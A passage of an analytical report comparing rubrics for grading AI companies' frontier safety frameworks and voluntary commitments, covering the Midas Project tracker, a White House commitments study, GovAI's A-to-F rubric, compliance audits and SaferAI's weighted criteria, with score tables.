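When Johnston launched the tracker, he asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and called them "one opinionated take". They were his view of how good the commitments were as written and, where he had evidence, as carried out. He invited feedback from anyone surprised by a grade. The press release nine days later reported the grades without his caution about taking them too seriously.

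Neither the launch post nor the press release includes a points system, weights, or cut-offs between grades. In the 2023 review of the Bletchley policies, an A meant 90% of the available points, and a company that disliked its grade could add up its own score and dispute particular items. Anthropic, which received a B-, could not work out from the announcement how close it was to a B or which change would have earned it one. Another grader with the same documents might well rank the companies similarly but give most of them different letters.

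The letter grades are harder to compare because they reflect both a policy's text and the company's conduct. By February 2025 Anthropic's policy was seventeen months old, so there had been time to see whether the company followed it, and what Johnston found may have raised or lowered its grade. A policy published in the week of the deadline had no record, so its grade could reflect only its text.

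Even so, the grades serve Johnston's purpose of showing outsiders that some voluntary frameworks are more credible than others, since that needs only a rough order. He also reported that compliance and quality were both much worse than he had hoped. Supporters of such frameworks often expect a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety to win talent and public trust, or a period of experiment from which lawmakers can later pick the best practices. Johnston saw little urgency in any such race. As for the experiment, the policies seemed to him to differ mostly in how vague they were while still claiming to manage risk. If he was right, the grades other than F mainly rank companies by how vague their policies are.

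### Whether the grades are still current

Johnston planned to update the tracker as companies released and changed their policies, but there is some evidence that this did not happen. An unofficial copy of The Midas Project's home page from March 2026 still introduces the tracker with its launch text. That text refers to sixteen companies, although there had been twenty signatories for over a year, and describes the deadline as one that "has now arrived". The Midas Project may have updated the tracker without changing the introduction, but without firmer evidence of an update, the grades are best read as describing February 2025.

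*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight signatories had still not published the framework they had promised as of November 2025. Two of them, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined too late to be included in the tracker. That leaves six, which is also the number of companies that received an F. If the Fs went to companies without a framework, all six grades were still accurate nine months after the deadline.

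The grades for companies that had published frameworks are much less reliable now because those companies have kept revising them. Anthropic's B- was for a policy that the company had already replaced by May 2025. After the retreat from pause commitments that Axios reported in July 2026, a new round of grading could well lower the grades of some of the companies with the most detailed policies.

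## A yes-or-no rubric: the study of the 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues published every score with a reason and, where they had one, a source. A company can therefore look up where it lost marks, which it cannot do with a grade from The Midas Project. No other yes-or-no rubric for a company pledge is documented as thoroughly.

The study grades the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, not the Seoul commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Ten of the sixteen have also agreed to the Seoul commitments, nine at the summit and Nvidia later. The method also works for the Seoul commitments because their preamble lists the same eight practices, and because grading either text requires turning loosely worded promises into questions with definite answers.

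### Eight commitments, thirty items

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives each commitment a heading and a short explanation. Wang and colleagues took thirty excerpts from it and made each one a rubric item. They kept the original wording to stay as close as possible to what the companies had promised. Each commitment has between two items (rewards for reporting flaws) and seven (public reporting). For each item, they also wrote a criterion specifying what evidence earns the point.

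The seventh commitment is a good example. Its heading promises to prioritise research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and privacy. In the explanation, companies commit "generally" to five things, and four of them became items:

| Item | What earns the point | Companies that got it, out of sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | A named team with the resources and authority to deal with risks | 2 |
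| Advance AI safety research | Safety research, or tools for safeguards and safety tests | 12 |
| Advance privacy | Work on privacy risks in generated text or stored user data | 10 |
| Protect children | Work against child sexual abuse material, for example with the non-profit Thorn | 11 |

The rubric has no item for the fifth promise, to "proactively manage the risks of AI", or for research on bias, although bias is in the heading. Adobe had researched fairness in AI but got no point for safety research because the authors did not count fairness as safety.

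The scores depend heavily on the choice of criteria. "Protecting children" could cover anything from chatbots that befriend ten-year-olds to the use of pupils' data, and the study narrowed it to one problem that companies publish evidence about. The study acknowledges that all four items are exceptionally broad. Companies also got credit for a helpful step even if they did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for its partnerships against child abuse material, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of such abuse.

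A rubric can quote a promise exactly and still change its meaning. Under the fourth commitment, companies promise to set up rewards for people who report flaws, *or* to include AI systems in their existing programmes. The rubric scores each half as a separate item, so a company must do both to get full marks. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta had extended an existing programme, and Inflection had set up a new one. All five had done what they promised, but each got one point out of two. With a single item for the whole promise, the average on this commitment would be 50% instead of 34%. A grader of the Seoul text would make the same mistake by requiring both of the measures that paragraph III lists after "such as".

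### Two scorers and 480 decisions

Scoring sixteen companies on thirty items required 480 decisions. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024, which they collected with help from an AI search tool. When an item concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1.

Two of the four authors then scored all 480 pairs independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), and all four authors settled the other 117 by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, doubts about how a promise applied to a given company, and uneven detail in the companies' documents.

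The authors call this substantial agreement, but two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree about 50% of the time. The scorers therefore got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. However, they were still writing the criteria as they scored, in response to their disagreements, so the 75.6% comes from an unfinished rubric. Two new scorers using the finished criteria would probably agree more often, but the authors report no second round of scoring.

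Wang and colleagues give three reasons for scoring every item 0 or 1. Small items split a commitment into pieces that a scorer can decide, narrow criteria leave less room for personal judgement, and the scorer has to set only one threshold per item. They concede that such items are "potentially reductive" and lose useful information. They add that other researchers could recover some of it by combining items or rescoring the published evidence on a finer scale.

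On the item for red-teaming coverage, yes-or-no scoring gave partial testing the same score as no testing. To earn the point, a company had to test for every risk that the White House listed: biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. Google's technical report described tests on a broad range of risks but not on tool use, so Google got a zero. Palantir, for which the authors found no red-teaming at all, also got a zero.

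Anthropic got the point, but the published reason mentions only national security, weapons, and trust and safety. Anthropic's document may well cover tool use and self-replication too, though a reader can't tell from the reason given. Google might fairly ask whether the study held both companies to the same standard. Making such questions possible is a real advantage of publishing the reasons.

### The scores

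OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 points (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 4 points (13%). The average score is 53% in the main text, while the abstracts of different versions give 52%, 53% and 54%.

| Commitment | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
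| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Labels for AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The two average scores for model weight security (protecting the files of numbers that make up a trained model from theft) differ because the authors scored Palantir in two ways. They did not consider it a frontier developer. In the headline result, Palantir is one of eleven companies with a zero, and the average is 17%. In the score tables, it gets all three points by default, which leaves ten zeros and raises the average to 23%.

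Defaults also inflate the score for labels. Eight companies had no flagship model that produces audio or images, and they got full marks for labelling content that they do not make. Among the other eight the average is 84%, still the best result on any commitment. (The authors recommend tailoring future commitments to the type of company.)

Every item has the same weight, so commitments with more items count more toward the total score. Public reporting counts three and a half times as much as rewards for reporting flaws, but the White House gave no sign that it thought public reporting was that much more important. If the eight commitments count equally instead, Microsoft (74%) overtakes Google (72%).

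The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Membership alone earned two of the points for information sharing, but these account for at most 7 percentage points of the gap. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had at least fifteen months to publish evidence, so the authors suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

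### What a zero means

A company gets a zero for any part of the pledge if the authors found no public document showing that it had kept that part. The company may have done nothing, done the work without publishing an account of it, or published something the authors missed. They note that companies bury documents or take them down.

Some companies that had done related work still got zeros. Salesforce reported nineteen internal red-teaming exercises but got a zero for internal red-teaming because the study found no evidence that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security. IBM sells security services to its clients but got zeros for the security of model weights because it did not clearly disclose using such measures for its own models.

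Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies never promised to publish most of this information. They name the sixth commitment, on public reporting, as the only exception. But the first commitment is also an exception, because in it the companies promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing about its procedures has therefore broken a promise, so it is not unfair to give it a zero for red-teaming.

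Model weight security is different because the companies promised only to protect the weights. A company that protects them very well but doesn't publicly describe how has kept its promise, yet it scores zero. It may have a good reason not to publish, since the authors accept that disclosing too much about security could weaken the protection.

The researchers reply that at least one company met each of the three items on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without harming themselves. This is a good argument for disclosure. Anthropic indicated in its safety policy that it has a programme against insider threats, and a spy learns very little from that. But the argument does not make silence evidence of weak security. The abstract describes the 17% as "systemically poor performance" on the commitment, but the figure shows only that companies reveal little about how they protect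 their weights.

### Which Seoul paragraphs could be scored this way

A score of zero would be stronger evidence of a broken promise under the Seoul commitments than under the White House ones. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework and, in paragraph VII, to be open about how they carry out the other paragraphs. A company with no public evidence on one of those paragraphs has probably fallen short of at least paragraph VII, unless the missing details are dangerous to publish or commercially sensitive.

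A grader would, however, have to write new items for paragraphs II to IV of the Seoul commitments, because none of the thirty items deals with thresholds or halting. The items roughly cover the practices in the Seoul preamble, which lacks the explanations behind some of those practices, such as the promise to protect children. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the paper behind the Bletchley review, lists nine safety processes and notes that many leading companies had committed to six of them in July 2023. Setting risk thresholds and being prepared to pause was not among the six.

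| Seoul paragraph | Would yes-or-no items work? | Closest White House item, and companies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | Yes | Internal red-teaming: 7 of 16 |
| II. Thresholds | Yes, for whether they exist and come with reasons and examples | None |
| III. Mitigations | Only with a strict criterion, or any list of safeguards passes | Cybersecurity for model weights: 4 of 16, leaving out Palantir's default point |
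| IV. Halting | Yes | None |
| V. Investment | Only for checks on whether safeguards still work | AI safety research: 12 of 16 |
| VI. Roles and resources | For named roles only | Trust and safety teams: 2 of 16 |
| VII. Transparency | Yes for public reports, sometimes for sharing with governments | Sharing with government: 2 of 16 |
| VIII. Part played by outsiders | Yes | External red-teaming: 8 of 16 |

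Paragraph IV is the easiest. When METR counted the frameworks with conditions for halting development, it was in effect scoring a yes-or-no item.

The duty under paragraph II to explain thresholds would need a written criterion. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that OpenAI has not included how it defined its thresholds, which is a clear zero. It also says that Google DeepMind attributes its thresholds to "ongoing analysis" of each area of risk without giving details. Two scorers could easily disagree about whether that counts as an explanation. If the criterion required the company to name the evidence or scenario behind each threshold, both would have to give it a zero.

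Paragraph VII includes a promise to share more detailed information with governments, but outsiders normally cannot see this sharing. The White House study partly solved this problem by relying on public agreements. It gave OpenAI and Anthropic the point for sharing with government because each had publicly agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. A grader can confirm that such an agreement exists without seeing what the company shares under it.

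Paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments, which promises sufficient resources, would be even harder to score than trust and safety teams were in the study. Apple had a Responsible AI team but got a zero because it published nothing to show that the team had any power. The Seoul promise would produce many similar zeros, since companies rarely publish the budget or authority of their safety staff.

Paragraph V sets no amount for investment, so every company will pass if a grader accepts any spending. All sixteen companies likewise passed the White House item on reporting what their models can do.

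## GovAI's rubric for grading safety frameworks from A to F

The rubric by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung starts from the question of whether a company's safety framework would keep risk at an acceptable level if the company followed it. Wang and colleagues instead assessed whether companies had done what they promised the White House. A company writes its own framework, so it can keep all its promises and still leave risk too high.

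GovAI researchers wrote the rubric for governments, academics and civil society. They wrote it between the Seoul summit and the deadline for publishing frameworks, when most signatories had no framework to grade. Its criteria may be so general because they had to suit documents that did not exist yet.

### Seven criteria

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* groups its seven criteria into three categories, which it matches roughly to the three outcomes in the Seoul text. Effectiveness corresponds to managing risk, adherence to accountability, and assurance to transparency. The rubric also has 21 indicators, which give a grader more specific things to look for.

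| Category | Criterion | What the grader has to judge | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| | Robustness | Would it still work if something went wrong or circumstances changed? | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Is the company able to do what the framework requires? | Difficulty of the commitments, competence of the developer |
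| | Compliance | Are its staff likely to follow the framework? | Ownership of tasks, incentives, monitoring |
| | Empowerment | Do the people in charge of the framework have the means to carry it out? | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the framework and the reasons for it? | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationale |
| | External scrutiny | Do outsiders examine the framework and how the company applies it? | Expert review, audits |

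The rubric only roughly matches the Seoul commitments. For example, the promise in paragraph V to keep investing in risk management belongs to the first Seoul outcome, but in the rubric it fits best under feasibility, which is part of adherence.

A causal pathway is the chain of events from a model's capability to the harm. Stelling and colleagues report that Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios, such as a model that breaks into a fully patched corporate network without human help. A grader can check whether a safeguard would interrupt any step of that attack, which she can't do if a framework names only "cyber risk".

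A commitment that raises a framework's credibility can lower its feasibility. A promise that no government will ever steal the company's model weights would be excellent for credibility if the company kept it, but probably no company can. A more modest promise might score lower on credibility but much higher on feasibility.

Compliance and empowerment are easy to confuse. A safety chief whose bonus depends on launching on time has a poor incentive to follow the framework, which is a compliance problem. It is an empowerment problem if she wants to follow the framework but the chief executive can overrule her. The Future of Life Institute raised an empowerment problem in July 2026, when it recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently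 of the executives.

The same sentence in a framework can raise its grade on one criterion and lower it on another. Cohere's framework excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models replicating themselves, because it considers research on these risks immature. Most companies give no reasons for what they exclude, so Cohere deserves some credit under transparency for explaining its rationale. A grader who thinks those risks are serious would lower the framework's credibility grade for the same exclusion.

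### Six grades

A framework receives a separate grade on each criterion: A, B, C, D, E or F. An A means "gold standard" and an F means "substandard". Three tests define each grade:

- how far the framework satisfies the criterion
- how much room for improvement remains
- whether the company's effort matches the stakes

Each lower grade means that the framework satisfies less of the criterion, has more room for improvement, and reflects effort that falls further short of what the risk warrants.

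Here is a passage from the framework of an invented company, East:

> A model needs safeguards if it lets beginners complete 40% of our virus-making exercise. We act at 30% to leave a margin. We add a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses, and our staff spend two weeks trying to get past it. We review this policy every year.

Two careful graders could disagree on whether East deserves a C or a D for robustness.

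| Test | The case for a C | The case for a D |
|---|---|---|
| Does it satisfy the criterion? | Mostly. It has a safety margin, a stress test and a yearly revision. | Only partly. There is one safeguard with no backup, and no reason for the size of the margin. |
| How much room for improvement? | Some. East should add a second safeguard. | A lot. East should also justify the margin, bring in outside testers and review the policy with each new model. |
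| Does the effort match the stakes? | Roughly. Two weeks is a fair amount of time to spend on one filter. | No. Two weeks of staff time is very little if a failure could start a pandemic. |

The graders agree on every fact in the passage, but more evidence could settle part of their dispute. For example, if East's previous model scored 12% on the exercise and its newest scored 28%, another jump of the same size would take the next model to 44%. East would then go from having no reason to act to exceeding its own danger level with one new model, and the first grader might accept that the margin is too small.

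The third test is harder to settle because it depends on how likely an engineered pandemic is and how many people it would kill, which a grader can't learn from East's framework. A grader who expects millions of deaths is unlikely to accept two weeks as enough, while one who thinks beginners would fail in the laboratory anyway may think it more than enough.

The second test also needs a point of comparison. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' plans for keeping control of a model that acts against their wishes mostly describe open research directions. A grader who compares the best of these plans with what anyone now knows how to do may see little room for improvement and give it a B, while one who compares it with what would be safe may see a great deal and give it an E.

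### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. The cheapest is a survey, in which experts each read a framework and grade it alone. An organiser can recruit many experts, and the spread of their grades shows where they disagree. But busy experts may skim, and nobody corrects a grader who misreads a passage. Graders also rely on what the company has published, which gives them little basis for judging criteria such as empowerment.

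The Future of Life Institute's index is the closest thing to such a survey in regular use, although it uses its own indicators. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed the same evidence and gave letter grades, which the institute averaged. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on a C or whether it is the average of high and low grades.

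A Delphi study adds further rounds to the survey. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s to combine expert forecasts. The experts first give their grades and reasons separately. The organiser then circulates the results without names, and the experts grade again, usually until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous professor.

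Suppose five experts grade East's robustness B, C, C, D and D. The expert who gave the B reads the others' reasons and learns that the filter is East's only safeguard, which she had missed. She changes her grade to a C in the second round, and the others keep theirs. This corrects her reading error, and the organiser can report the remaining split between C and D as a real disagreement about the stakes.

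A Delphi study takes more of the experts' time, and some may drop out between rounds. Agreement at the end is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people may move towards the majority when they are tired of arguing or assume the others know better. The experts still can't see anything the company keeps private.

An auditor can go into the company, read internal documents and interview staff. This is a large advantage when grading adherence, because whether people follow a framework depends on budgets, incentives and habits that companies rarely publish. But an audit is the most expensive method and needs the company's cooperation.

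Schuett and a larger group of researchers later examined the practical side of audits in detail. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, sort the available evidence into four levels:

- **Structural:** public statements, organisation charts, board minutes and interviews with senior executives.
- **Procedural:** internal reports, approval emails and descriptions of how systems work.
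- **Operational:** staff interviews, meetings and walkthroughs of the work as people do it.
- **Technical:** test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests of the models.

A reviewer who stops at the first level puts little burden on the company, but is likely to miss the gap between the rules and daily practice. Each further level gives a firmer finding but exposes more secrets. A study that Homewood and colleagues cite counted 247 security incidents that third parties of various kinds caused at public companies in other industries between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by vetting the reviewers, logging which files they open and keeping the most sensitive papers in a supervised room. Staff may also censor themselves once they know an outsider will read their messages.

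It is unclear who should do the reviews. The big accounting firms have long experience with audits but limited knowledge of frontier AI, so Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with a firm that evaluates models. Some costs are fixed regardless of the review's size, so small companies may not be able to afford one.

### A framework that works and a promise kept

Homewood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of outside review. In a compliance review, the reviewer checks whether the company follows its framework. In an adequacy review, the reviewer judges whether the framework, and the way the company implements it, would be enough to deal with the risks. Their paper is about compliance reviews, whereas scoring the effectiveness category of the GovAI rubric calls for an adequacy review.

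One way to check compliance is to turn each commitment into yes-or-no questions. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example in which a company must keep its safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model's risk is acceptable. The reviewer checks five things, including whether two named people monitor the safety case and whether the company reviews its list of threats every quarter. Different reviewers with the same access should mostly give the same answers.

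All five answers could be yes even if the argument was wrong from the start. Suppose the model failed a badly designed test, and the company concluded that the model couldn't help make a virus. Two people could then monitor that flawed argument for years. A grader using the GovAI rubric would have to judge whether the test was good, which takes knowledge of virology and leaves more room for dispute.

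The opposite failure is a good framework that nobody follows. Adherence covers part of this problem, but mostly as a forecast, because a grader can judge whether a company is likely to follow a new framework before there is any record of its conduct. That record can later change the forecast. For instance, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. That is a reason to grade xAI lower on compliance, but it doesn't show whether its framework would work if followed.

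The GovAI rubric is a poor test of whether a company kept the Seoul commitments, since a company that never signed them could deserve an A. GovAI did not design the rubric for that purpose.

### Limitations, and no real grades so far

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge six limitations, three of which directly affect the grades: the criteria are subjective, the tiers are hard to tell apart, and the criteria have no weights. East's case shows how the first two combine. The two scorers in the White House study agreed on only about three quarters of their decisions, even on yes-or-no items. Six letter grades give graders more ways to differ. Stelling and colleagues add that a criterion like "robustness" doesn't specify which practices would satisfy it.

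The lack of weights matters most to a reader who wants a single grade. Suppose one framework gets an A on both effectiveness criteria and an F on all three adherence criteria, while another gets a C on everything. The first would work well if the company followed it, but the company almost certainly won't. Choosing weights would not solve this, because a strong grade in one category can't make up for a complete failure in the other. It seems better to keep the seven grades separate, as long as readers look at all of them.

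A grader also needs to know a good deal about biology, computer security and corporate governance to apply all seven criteria well. Few people know all three, and some of the best-qualified people work for the companies being graded or depend on them for access to models. A panel can cover more subjects than one grader, but its organiser still has to check for conflicts of interest.

The paper's only table of grades is hypothetical, and nobody appears to have published grades for real frameworks under the rubric since. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues still described the rubric as a proposal that its authors had not applied, and they scored the twelve published frameworks with their own criteria. They expect frameworks that score well on their criteria to do well on the GovAI rubric too, but they did not test this by grading the frameworks both ways. A first trial would be manageable,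 since twelve frameworks and seven criteria make 84 grades for each expert, far fewer than each scorer gave in the White House study.

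## SaferAI's 65 weighted criteria

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. The criteria do not come from the Seoul text. Their rubric is the longest of the five, and only it and the White House study include a written reason for every score.

### A standard from aviation and nuclear power

The criteria are based on *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts practices from high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking to frontier AI. Campos and colleagues found that the companies' safety policies generally ignore the risk management literature. The policies lacked a well-defined limit on acceptable risk, a systematic search for risks, and even rough estimates of how large the risks are. Campos, Papadatos and Murray, three of the six people who wrote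 the paper, also worked on the scores, so SaferAI is grading companies against a standard its own staff helped write.

A company can satisfy the Seoul text and still score poorly on SaferAI's criteria. West, the invented company with the four-sentence framework, would get no points for internal audit, a risk committee, whistleblower protection or a probability attached to its danger level. Its framework mentions none of these, and the Seoul text doesn't require them.

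The criteria hold AI companies to the practices of older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, which learned much of what they know from accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI companies can't rely on learning from accidents because some of the harms could be global or irreversible, so they need good risk management earlier in their history than other industries did. They also call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a new field. Some of the methods that the criteria call for may not exist yet for AI.

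### Four dimensions and their weights

| Dimension | Criteria | What a framework should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | The known risks, a search for unknown ones, and step-by-step accounts of how each could lead to harm |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | A limit on acceptable risk, with measurable thresholds for capabilities and for safeguards |
| Risk treatment | 21 | Security, safeguards against misuse, evidence that a model will not act against its developer's wishes, and checks that all this still works |
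| Risk governance | 20 | Who decides, who can object, who audits, and what the board, the staff and the public find out |

The second dimension is a stricter version of the if-then rule in the companies' own policies. If a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of danger such as a test result, reaches its threshold, then a key control indicator has to meet a threshold too. A key control indicator is a measurable sign that the safeguards work, such as how often attempts to trick a model into harmful answers succeed. Most companies have some version of the risk indicator, but none scored above 10% for putting a number on how well its safeguards against misuse must work.

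Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Within a dimension, SaferAI weights the criteria unequally, according to its judgement of their importance. Multiplying out the weights listed in the appendix gives each criterion's share of the total. Coverage of the main known risks accounts for 5%, and a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference for about 0.2%.

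The promise to halt accounts for 3.25%, so a company that deleted it would lose at most about three points out of a hundred.

### Seven steps from 0 to 100%

| Score | How well the framework addresses the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not at all |
| 10% | Barely, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partially, with limited information |
| 50% | Moderately, with a structured approach but important gaps |
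| 75% | Well, with substantial detail and only minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellently, with comprehensive detail |
| 100% | To the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the ends because the authors thought that distinguishing nothing from almost nothing takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers. The larger steps in the middle mean that choosing "moderately" over "partially" doubles a company's score on a criterion, and the authors admit that the boundary between the two is not always sharp. Some of the full definitions also refer to implementation, which a scorer who reads only the framework has to infer.

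Only one of the 780 scores is perfect. Anthropic received it for setting out how often it will test its models, both in calendar time and in growth of computing power. All twelve companies scored zero on the same three criteria, including the one on not interfering with outside evaluators.

### "Will" and "may"

A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than discretionary language ("we may consider"). Stelling and colleagues reason that a framework is partly meant to let staff, regulators and the public examine a company's plans before the danger arrives, and that a plan the company need not follow gives them little to examine.

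Two companies lost points under this rule after they weakened the wording of their frameworks. In one version, Google DeepMind wrote that a model's safety case "will be updated" through new threat models and further attacks on the model's safeguards. In the next, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", and its score for monitoring its safeguards went down. xAI lost points on several criteria when it replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework between February and August 2025.

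But the rule has no fixed deduction, and the scorers did not apply it evenly. Four companies, including OpenAI and xAI, share the top score of 50% on the halt criterion. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at its highest capability level. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", a commitment the authors themselves call heavily hedged. If "may" had capped a score at 25%, xAI would have lost only about 0.8 points from its total, but readers could have relied on the rule.

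Companies are sometimes being honest when they write "may", since nobody knows which safeguards will work on a model that doesn't exist yet. SaferAI's method doesn't distinguish between a company that hedges because it is unsure and one that hedges to keep its options open.

### Two routes to the same credit

On some criteria, such as security, a company can earn full credit in more than one way. Normally, 60% of the security score depends on how precisely the company describes its measures and 40% on its proof that they are sufficient. A separate score for outside verification replaces this combined score if it is higher. A company that prefers to keep its security details private could therefore do just as well by committing to a strong outside check.

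Anthropic scored 50% for its description and 25% for its proof, which combine to 40%. Its score for outside verification was lower, at 25%, so it kept the 40%. The same rule applies to safeguards against misuse. No company scored above 25% for outside verification on either security or misuse safeguards, and none raised its overall score on either through it.

There are also two ways to meet the risk identification criterion on whether a company justifies leaving risks out. A company can give strong reasons for each omission, or it can cover all the main risks and break "loss of control" down into more specific dangers. Stelling and colleagues say Google DeepMind breaks down loss of control and is the only company to cover all four of the areas they suggest: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI that does AI research. That seems to meet the criterion in the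 second way, yet Google DeepMind got 10%.

The scorers may have had a finer breakdown in mind, but this reading of the checklist is debatable, and it affects the ranking. The criterion is worth 5% of the total, and full marks would have raised Google DeepMind from 20% to 25% and from fifth place to third.

### Risk tolerance, from checklist to score

A risk tolerance is the largest risk a company is willing to accept. The first criterion on the subject requires a framework to state one clearly and explicitly for each kind of risk. The tolerance can be a number or just a description of a scenario.

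| Company | Score | What the framework offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 10% | Thresholds that mark a "heightened risk of severe harm" | A definition of severe harm, and any limit for models that act against their developer's wishes |
| Amazon | 25% | "Severe public safety risks", plus thresholds such as a model that lets a non-expert reliably make and use a weapon of mass destruction | An explicit maximum |
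| Anthropic | 25% | A promise to keep risk below "acceptable levels", plus similar thresholds | A definition of acceptable |
| xAI | 50% | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from misuse | A limit for loss of control |
| Meta | 75% | A list of catastrophic outcomes that it must try to prevent, for each kind of risk it covers | Detail, such as how much economic damage counts as "widespread" |

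None of the first three companies states a tolerance. The scorers inferred one from the capability thresholds, so Amazon and Anthropic got some credit. Amazon's example of a non-expert with a weapon is concrete enough for a reader to judge whether the limit is in the right place. Google DeepMind's thresholds are harder to judge because they depend on the undefined term. Its cyber threshold, for instance, is a model that adds expected harm "at severe scale".

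Meta's lead over xAI is more debatable. xAI gave numbers and Meta did not, but Meta covered each of its kinds of risk and xAI left one out. Meta has no loss-of-control risks in its framework at all, so it had fewer limits to state. (It loses points for that omission under risk identification.)

Anthropic's 25% then goes through four rounds of averaging:

1. Two stricter criteria require a tolerance with probabilities attached. Anthropic scored 0% on both, and the average of the three is 8%.
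2. That average makes up 80% of the score for setting a tolerance. The other 20% is for how the company arrived at it, such as by consulting the public or regulators. Anthropic scored 0% there too, which brings it to 7%.
3. Setting a tolerance makes up 35% of risk analysis and evaluation. The other 65% is for turning the tolerance into working thresholds, where Anthropic scored 29%. The result for the dimension is 21%.
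4. The total is the plain average of Anthropic's four dimension scores, 26, 21, 41 and 49, which is 34.25. The authors report it as 34%.

If Anthropic had copied Meta's approach and scored 75% on the first criterion, its total would have gone up by about one point.

The borrowed standard is hardest to meet on the two stricter criteria. In the glossary, an ideal tolerance would be something like a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. No company scored above 10% on the first criterion, and all twelve scored zero on the second, which requires numbers for both severity and probability.

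Stelling and colleagues have a good argument for wanting such numbers. A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it states one, and if that level is only implicit in its choice of safeguards, outsiders cannot dispute it or notice when it rises. But nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance that a particular model will help cause a pandemic. Because the criteria mostly test whether a commitment exists and not whether it is any good, a company could raise its score by publishing a figure with little basis.

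### The results

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
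| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The totals run from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and no company reaches 50% in any dimension. Companies with similar totals can have very different frameworks. xAI published the most detailed account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, but it scored zero for security because it says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon describes its security measures in nearly three pages, including its encryption standards, and has the best security score of the twelve (74%), but it gives no reason for leaving out manipulation or loss of control.

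The peer ceiling is the score an imaginary company would get if it copied the best provision on each criterion from the companies' frameworks. It combines the highest score that any company got on each of the 65 criteria, using the usual weights.

Different companies lead on the four decision-making criteria. Microsoft scores highest for naming who is responsible for each risk (75%), G42 for having a risk committee of senior managers (90%), and Nvidia for its incident plans (75%). Six companies tie for the best rules on whether to go ahead with a model (75%). These four top scores average 79%, while the highest decision-making score for any single company is G42's 54%.

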